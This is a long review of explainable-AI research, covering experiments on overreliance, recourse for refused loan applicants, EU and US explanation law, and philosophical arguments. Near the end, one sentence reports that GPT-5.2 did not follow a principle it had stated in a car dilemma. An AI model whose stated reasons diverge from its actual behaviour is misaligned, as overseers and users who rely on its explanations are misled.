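Suppose that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of other lesions. The weight of bleeding is log 4, which is positive, so it supports carcinoma. If 10% of carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of other lesions, the weight of itching is log 0.5, which is negative. If the signs are independent, their weights can be added. The sum here is log 2, so finding both signs doubles the odds that a lesion is a carcinoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this measure to images of skin lesions to show the evidence for and against different diagnoses.

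### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's.

| What people saw | Matched when the model was right | Matched when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence on it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
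| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence on all three prices, with the answer hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Evidence on all three prices made people much better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and they took no longer than the other groups. But they matched its right answers somewhat less often than people who saw a recommendation. The gain outweighed this loss with a model that was wrong half of the time. If the same rates held for a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the design would lower accuracy, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one.

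*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

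| Help given | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in score were not significant, and with only four estimates per person they could easily be chance. But evaluative AI took significantly longer than a bare recommendation. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence on both sides every time. When they described how they decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics of the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people working alone. They may have been leaving some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

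The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed all the evidence automatically. They also offered three options, whereas Kornowicz asked a yes-or-no question. With two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so examining each in turn is less useful. Neither experiment tested experts making important decisions, the situation Miller had in mind.

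### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but interrupts people before they can accept it without thinking. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. The warning about unusual apartments in the pricing experiments also interrupted people, though it told them what to look at. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. One made people decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

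Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers the first step, picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
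| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was practically the same with and without forcing. Judging from the figures, accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

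People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. Across the whole experiment, people who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into a higher and a lower half by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves pick the right ingredient. But only the higher half improved significantly on the whole task, including the replacement (from 2% correct to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the lower half). The higher half also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half rated both about equally.

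Miller objects that forcing still presents the case for a single answer. In this view, it is only Bluster pausing before giving an opinion.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that people make by weighing effort against reward, often without being aware of it. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer. A simple way to value each strategy is

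value = probability of being right × reward − cost of effort

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, accepting its answers earns an average of 40 cents each and takes almost no effort. Checking carefully raises the average to nearly 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the person would make the extra effort for less than 10 cents. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, that threshold falls to a fifth of a cent.

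An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is too much work to do alone but the explanation is easy to check. If the task is easy, people can catch mistakes without an explanation. If checking the explanation takes as much work as the task, they have little reason to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations did not reduce overreliance in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were easy to judge and the arguments about the law school questions were hard to follow.

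They tested the account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion, as in Fok and Weld's maze.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they overrelied on it more in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in 10-by-10 mazes. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance at either size. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people more accurate. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same path but were much harder to follow. They led to more overreliance than the highlights did and appeared to be no better than no explanation.

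In the largest mazes, people also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In another study, participants could give up part of their payment to get an explanation. They gave up more for highlights than for written directions, and more for help with medium mazes than with easy ones.

The researchers also tried turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. In this small group of 15 people, nobody followed a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but few real systems could offer such a display, and a system that can detect where its path crosses a wall could also have rejected the path itself.

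The account fits the other designs fairly well. Cognitive forcing makes it less convenient to accept advice blindly, for example by adding a 30-second wait, while the buttons in Kornowicz's experiment meant that seeing the evidence took slightly more effort. But Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to uncertain or high-stakes decisions, which would include lending, or to explanations such as SHAP that give only a rough idea of how the model works.

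### Explaining the model's uncertainty

People could also save their effort for the cases where the model is least sure. A confidence percentage can indicate which cases those are, but not why the model is unsure. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), develops a method that finds passages that agree or conflict with each other and has a language model describe how they affect its certainty. The thesis includes an experiment on such explanations, first published in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026).

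In the experiment, 208 online participants each saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw neither. The model was wrong about half of the claims.

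| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. All three groups saw the certainty percentage, and people used high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (63% compared with 47%). Explaining the uncertainty in words had no measurable additional effect, and some participants found the text contradictory.

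The documents seem to have mattered more. People said they used them in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so the explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the explanations more and the documents less. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

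Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In early trials with no time limit, people mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit and asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's verdict. "More research" was always a safe answer to a wrong verdict, so the study's results make resisting bad advice look easier than it would be for someone who has to give a final answer.

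In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model that cited sources they could inspect. When they changed an answer, the change was for the better nearly five times as often as for the worse. The study compared answers with and without the model, so the sources may have contributed little to the improvement.

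### Different support for different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two very different tasks. The first used visual puzzles that asked people to infer the missing panel of a pattern.

In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation.

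A second study gave 100 people one of five kinds of support, with an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Unaided people got 24.6% right, and those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option to the AI's answer made no significant difference. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, at 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that this group would have scored 69.5% if the AI's answer had automatically replaced the person's whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second. This means that people in the group overrode the AI in many cases where it was clearly the better guide.

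The third study used law school admission questions, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Each of the four groups had 20 people.

| Added to the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

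People with the language model's explanations outperformed both the other groups and the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so greater trust in the AI cannot explain the whole gain. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

Perhaps the results differed between the tasks because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but find it hard to match a description of a visual pattern to the picture. But the result fits poorly with the suggestion by Vasconcelos and colleagues that arguments about such questions take too much work to check. It also differs from the much larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations of law school questions did not improve on a confidence score. The groups in the new study were small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for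 corrected mistakes, which may be a copying error. In the second puzzle study, different AI models supplied the different kinds of support, so the models' mistakes could also have differed.

### Auditing a system that gives no recommendation

Designs that help people with individual decisions can leave them unable to audit or correct the model. Miller's doctor thinks about the patient's symptoms, not about how the system arrived at its evidence, and that evidence may be wrong. In a follow-up by Le and colleagues, all the evidence about one house favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the true price was high. The evidence for and against each price came from the same faulty model, so seeing both did not help them catch the error.

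Miller replies that evaluative AI changes what decision-makers see and does not replace other uses of explainable AI, such as verification and regulation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, likewise describes evaluative AI as reframing explainability rather than replacing it. The system still needs an underlying model, which developers can examine with the usual methods. Le and colleagues, for example, hid the model's predictions from participants but still recorded them and compared them with the correct answers, as an auditor could also do.

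Decision-makers can also make some corrections themselves. Le and colleagues give the example of a skin image in which dense hair counts heavily towards a diagnosis. A doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant can ignore it and rely on the remaining evidence. This corrects the decision for one patient, but the model will keep making the same mistake unless the doctor can report it to someone who can change the model.

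The reply is most convincing when the evidence comes directly from the model's calculation. In the house-price system, the model's predictions and the weights came from the same probabilities, so an auditor who found a misleading weight would have found a fault in the model. If a language model writes the arguments for and against each option, however, an auditor can't assume that correcting a bad argument would correct the model.

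## Explanations for people affected by a decision, and what the law asks for

A loan officer can overrule a model, but an applicant who is refused a loan can only accept the decision, challenge it or try again later. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out three aims for explanations to people in this position: to help them understand why they got the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a different result in future.

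Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for all three aims. A lender can produce them without revealing how its model works, and a layperson can understand them. But the aims require different information, and a counterfactual supplies only some of it.

### What a refused applicant needs to know

The applicant earning 55,000 learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved them at 60,000. This helps them understand the refusal and is all the information they need to change the outcome.

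The counterfactual may help them contest the refusal, depending on their complaint. If they earn 65,000 and the bank recorded the wrong figure, it shows that they were refused because of the error. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person. Someone who doesn't know which ones mattered would have to check them all.

If the recorded income is correct, the applicant's best argument is that the cutoff is too strict because people earning 55,000 repay their loans. The counterfactual doesn't show whether they do, and the applicant has no access to the bank's repayment records.

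An applicant who suspects discrimination needs figures on how the model treats many different people. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias.

Changing the outcome can also be a poor substitute for contesting it. Suppose the applicant takes a second job to reach 60,000 and gets the loan. They would have repaid it on their old income, so the extra work only made up for the model's mistake. The next person who earns 55,000 will get the same refusal. A successful challenge to the cutoff would have helped both.

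### The cheapest change that works

Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing something within their control. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, test for it by searching for the cheapest feasible change that flips the decision:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to g(x + a) = "approve" and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's current features, a is a change to them, g is the model and A(x) is the set of changes the person could make. For example, A(x) excludes any change to age, and it allows someone to gain a PhD but not to lose one. The cost function can depend on percentiles, so that a raise has a higher cost if it requires the applicant to overtake a larger share of the population.

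If the search finds a solution, it shows the applicant the easiest way to get approved. Otherwise, it proves that they have no recourse. The method can also produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. In their hypothetical example, an applicant could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

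A model can be easy to read and still offer people no recourse, meaning no way to change its decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example with two features, whether a person is at least 60 years old and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. In the example's data, the most accurate model approves only younger people with enough savings. It refuses older applicants however much they save, although 10 of the 40 older people with enough savings repaid. An older applicant who would repay therefore has a good reason to contest the decision.

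### Features that matter but cannot help

A feature attribution for that older applicant could correctly name age as a main reason for the refusal. The explanation would be faithful to the model but would not help the applicant get a loan. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse". The problem also affects features that people can change. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a large attribution does not establish what would happen if the feature changed, so an applicant might improve a highly ranked feature and be refused again.

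Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, which is the probability that a random feasible change to one feature leads to approval:

μⱼ(x) = P( g(x + a) = "approve" | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) is the set of feasible changes to feature j, together with any knock-on effects. For instance, someone who builds up a longer account history also gets older.

In one of their examples, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions change the decision, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always changes the decision and scores 1, while age scores 0.

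They tested the idea on three public lending datasets. For each person a model refused, they listed the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends giving four reasons. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, as percentages of the people refused.

| Dataset | Could get approved by changing one feature | LIME list had no such feature | SHAP list had no such feature | SHAP list limited to changeable features had no such feature |
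|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (5,842 people) | 41.0 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| German credit (1,000) | 74.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 72.4 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 33.1 |

Some of these failures were unavoidable because no list of single features could have helped. In the FICO data, 36.8% of the people refused would have had to change at least two features together, and 22.2% could not get approved whatever they did. For the other 41.0%, changing one feature would have been enough, and SHAP identified such a feature for just over half of them. In the German data, SHAP identified one for nobody, although about three-quarters of the people refused had such a feature.

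Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, helped in every row, but many lists still had no useful feature.

Lists based on responsiveness scores contain only features that a person could change to get a different decision, so people without such a feature get no list. When people have no way to change a refusal, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. This would stop people from wasting effort, but people who cannot change a decision have all the more reason to contest it, which requires knowing the reasons. A lender could instead give everyone the main reasons and mark the ones worth acting on.

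The score also depends on which changes count as feasible. Suppose any income up to 100,000 is equally likely for the applicant earning 55,000. Income then scores 0.4, because 40% of the range is above the cutoff. If the range extends to 200,000, the score rises to 0.7, even though a raise is no easier to get. Cheon and colleagues describe a version that accounts for how hard each change is. Their experiments show which features could lead to approval, but they had no human participants, so they don't show whether applicants would do better with these lists.

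### Approval without a better chance of repaying

A change can win approval without making a person more likely to repay. With a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only income change that would win approval was a drop of at least 581, though earning less would not make a loan easier to repay. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model named even one feature that would reliably help applicants if they moved it far enough in the direction they would expect.

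Lending models learn patterns among past borrowers, which may not show what happens when a person changes. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, which "need not reflect reality". They give the example of someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If a lender did this, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation.

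The flipset has the same problem. Paying off debt and cancelling two credit cards would each lead the model to approve the loan. Paying off debt probably does make a new loan easier to repay, but cancelling the cards may not, if people with many cards default more often because they are already short of money.

Lenders therefore worry that applicants will game a model if they know how it works. If enough likely defaulters cancel cards before applying, the number of cards will no longer help predict default. Wachter and colleagues list gaming, trade secrets and other people's privacy among companies' reasons for secrecy. They argue that a limited number of counterfactuals reveals much less than full disclosure. That is plausible for a model with hundreds of features, but in the loan example, the single figure of 60,000 reveals the entire rule.

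Lenders can also make gaming harder by relying on features that people cannot change. Ustun and colleagues recognise this as a legitimate reason to include such features, but they can leave people without recourse. Disclosure does the least harm when the changes that get people approved also make them more likely to repay.

An applicant who follows good advice may still be refused. A better-paid job may help with income but leave the applicant with less time at their current employer, which the model might count against them. The bank may also replace the model before the applicant tries again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

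### The EU's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) provides for rights to have a human step in, to express a view and to contest the decision.

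In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Such a right appears only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. They read Article 15 as requiring only general information about how a system works.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information it sent suggested her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not afford the contract.

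The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. It said the main purpose of this right is to let them use their rights to express their view and contest the decision. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must still give an explanation even if the system is complex.

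The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the law in effect requires it to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a different assessment from the one it described to the customer, it also had to explain the one it used.

The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but it only partly helps people contest decisions. Together with the separate right to see one's own data, a counterfactual can reveal that a decision used the wrong income, but it cannot show that the income cutoff is unreasonable. The explanation the Court describes covers how a company produced a score, not how well the score predicts who will pay.

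Companies also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

### The AI Act's three audiences

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. It has separate provisions for organisations that use high-risk systems, the people who oversee those systems and the people their decisions affect. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as the industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

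| Provision | Whom it serves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | The means to understand its limits, watch for overreliance and override its output |
| Article 86 | The person affected | A clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

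Articles 13 and 14 are both about making good decisions with a system, but they can conflict. A bank might add explanations to help its officers interpret the model's output, yet in several experiments explanations made people follow wrong advice more often. To satisfy Article 14, the bank would need evidence that its officers can still catch the model's mistakes.

Article 86 is closer to the GDPR right but covers more decisions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the article also applies when a human makes the decision based on a system's output. An applicant could therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision.

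Most of this was due to apply to lending from 2 August 2026. But in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, along with the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The first of them appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

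The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a refused applicant would have trouble using it in December 2026, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet. For high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, the Act will apply to the companies behind them only if the systems' designs change significantly from then on. The exceptions are the Act's bans on certain practices and a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this currently leaves Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to, although a court might interpret it differently. For now, the GDPR is the more dependable basis for a request.

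### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For about half a century, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give people the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. According to Cheon and colleagues, these notices are meant to reveal discrimination, expose errors in the applicant's data and show people how to get approved in future.

Those aims overlap with the three that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the legal duty is to give reasons. Many lenders choose the reasons with SHAP or LIME. Cheon and colleagues accept that these methods can identify genuine principal reasons. A notice could therefore satisfy the wording of the law without telling the applicant anything useful to change.

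Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a flipset to the notice. The applicant earning 55,000 would then learn that income was the reason and that 60,000 would be enough. To challenge the cutoff, the applicant would still need the lender's repayment records, or a regulator with the power to inspect them.

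## Whether understanding is worth having apart from its use

Suppose a refused applicant receives an accurate explanation that reveals no error in their data, no grounds to contest the decision and nothing they could change. EU law may entitle them to that explanation anyway. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it does the applicant any good, and they similarly disagree about what scientists and AI developers should want from explanations.

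### Explanations as means to an end

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) starts from the principle that a rational person with an end that concerns what they know or believe ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further that end. A researcher therefore has to state what the explanation is about, who will receive it and what they want it for before anyone can judge whether LIME, a counterfactual or another method is suitable.

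Buchholz finds that counterfactuals suit applicants who want to identify and contest a bad decision, but not those who want a different result next time, because a counterfactual leaves out the real-world effects of the applicant's actions.

This account doesn't settle whether understanding matters for its own sake. Someone who simply wants to understand a model also has a goal, and under the principle, they should use whatever brings understanding.

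In the informal essay *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it improves and describe how people would use the explanation to do that task better. If nobody has said what a method is for, it is hard to tell whether it has failed. The decision-theoretic framework she developed with Guo and Ustun makes this requirement precise. Her main evidence is that explanation methods have repeatedly become popular before critics exposed their blind spots.

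A reader of the essay objected that a task's scoring rule can leave out what the decision-maker cares about. An AI adviser might correctly predict that a student would regret majoring in physics. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would make their decisions worse when scored by later regret, but it may make them better by the students' own values.

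Hullman agrees that explanations can have value when researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. She doubts that this excuses much existing work, which mostly has unclear goals even where a well-defined task would be appropriate. Her reply still treats explanations as a means to an end, since the indignant student used one to make a decision. But it also implies that an experiment can miss a real benefit because its designer scored the wrong thing.

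### Reaching the same ends by other routes

People who want explanations as a means to some other goal may be able to reach that goal more directly. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that they often can, and that treating interpretability as the problem hides other solutions.

A doctor may want a justification for relying on a model's diagnosis. Krishnan's answer is that a sufficiently reliable process provides one, whether or not the doctor knows how it works. A bank that wants to avoid discrimination can compare outcomes across groups and correct the model without explaining individual decisions. Someone who disagrees with a model has to reconcile its judgement with their own, and here Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the model considered. (Many researchers would call a list of those features an explanation, so this part of the dispute is partly about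 words.)

Krishnan also doubts that explaining how a network computed its answer would justify that answer. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, repeats its comparison to asking a person for their reasons and being told which of their neurons fired.

Buijsman (2026) objects in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a reliable model doesn't guarantee reliable decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the model, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with it. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those given an 85% accurate model put in less effort and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one.

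These experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would provide what is missing. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have shown little benefit. He thinks they failed to make people understand the model, so tests of them give little evidence about what real understanding would do. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues count against this, because people who understood the model better did not use it better.

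Buijsman recommends giving opaque models roles in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. One health insurer lets a model approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. Every rejected claimant can then get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. Another system suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results. These designs support Krishnan's point as much as Buijsman's, because they make decisions explainable without making the model explainable.

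### Situations nobody tested

A task can only measure the value of an explanation in the situations its designer included. Suppose a bank's officers have learned to overrule the model when it refuses people earning between 50,000 and 60,000. The bank then opens a branch in a town where only people earning at least 60,000 repay. Officers who know only the model's old errors will keep overruling these refusals, now wrongly. Officers who also know that the model uses a cutoff of 60,000 can compare it with what they learn about local borrowers.

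A supporter of task-based evaluation would reply that the bank should test the model again in the new town. That is good advice if the test is quick and the bank knows that conditions have changed. But repayment takes years to observe, and developers of advanced AI worry about situations that they can't safely stage or haven't thought of. Understanding a model still has practical value for them, but they can't measure that value in advance.

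### What scientists want from a model

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes the proximate aim of an explanation from its ultimate aim. The terms come from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who applied them to causes. A mass of cold air may be the proximate cause of a warbler's migration, while the lack of food in winter is an ultimate cause. In explainable AI, the proximate aim is to explain some aspect of a model to someone, and the ultimate aim depends on the setting.

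Boge takes the ultimate aim in medicine to be using the most reliable methods with patients' consent, or simply saving lives. Boge cites a conference where people were asked to choose between having a tumour removed by a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and by a robot, with a 2% risk. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and they could not ask about it. All but one chose the human. An explanation that persuaded patients to accept the robot would save lives, but a false explanation might do the same, so only the requirement of consent gives a reason to prefer a true one.

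Boge argues that the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon. A biologist who uses a neural network to predict the shapes of proteins wants to understand proteins, and understanding the network is useful if it helps with that. Buchholz, Hullman and Krishnan could all agree that explaining a model is a proximate aim, but still disagree with Boge about whether understanding can be an ultimate aim or matters only for what people do with it.

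One might object that science can manage with models that are reliable but opaque. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists who classify data themselves cannot fully explain their own judgements either. Irrelevant features may influence them unconsciously, yet their colleagues can have good reasons to trust the results.

Boge can accept this, because trusting a prediction is different from understanding what it predicts. Scientists might study how a successful model makes its predictions and learn a new way to approach the subject. They might also build an explanatory theory that reproduces the predictions. Physicists have tried this by searching for physically meaningful variables that match a network's decisions and by turning what a network has learned into readable formulas. Boge notes that they have so far used well-understood benchmark data, and these methods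 may be much harder to apply to new phenomena.

### Answering for a decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people often need explanations to be morally responsible for decisions they make with AI. They rely on the widely discussed condition that a person is responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution.

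In their main example, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, on a system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He knows he is rejecting April, but he can't know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation showed that the system had relied on her race, or on her college and postcode, he could at least become suspicious and check.

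In a second version of the example, Herbert ranks April among the top three applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a tendency for people with her combination of qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Without knowing the reasons for the system's ranking, Herbert cannot tell which it is, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the recommendation or not. Baum and colleagues argue that the system's past record may not settle the question, because Herbert's own record may be equally good and it is often hard to establish whether earlier hires were the best available.

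They conclude that Herbert needs a reason explanation, which states what information the system used, whether that information counted for or against the applicant, and how strongly. He could then see whether he disputes the facts the system used or the weight it gave them.

According to Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, current methods cannot give a model's reasons for its decisions. On one view, reasons are internal states that lead someone to act. Graff argues that it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to taking something as a point in favour of a decision. On another view, giving a person's reasons means showing how their decision made sense from their perspective. This requires beliefs and concerns that others can recognise, which Graff says these models lack. He recommends treating the output of explanation methods as causal explanations,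 because talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on the models too much.

Baum and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They count information as a system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Graff's argument seriously challenges that use of the word "reason", but much of the case for explanations does not depend on using it that way. If Herbert learns that April's race lowered her score, he knows enough to recognise discrimination, even if her race was only a cause of the score and not the system's reason for it.

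*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people often adjust their later behaviour to fit the reasons they give. A manager who says she judged an applicant on experience has some motive to apply the same standard to the next one. A model's explanations may not have this effect on its later behaviour. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 did not follow the principle it had stated.

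The argument from responsibility also depends on Herbert receiving a faithful explanation and reading it correctly. Otherwise, an explanation could make him seem responsible for discrimination he still had no fair chance of detecting.

### Justifying a model or questioning it

In the position paper *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek divide explainable AI into two cultures. One produces explanations for people, for example to justify a model's outputs to its users. The other uses explanations to question the model, to find and fix its faults or, if it performs well, to learn from it. Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected the second.

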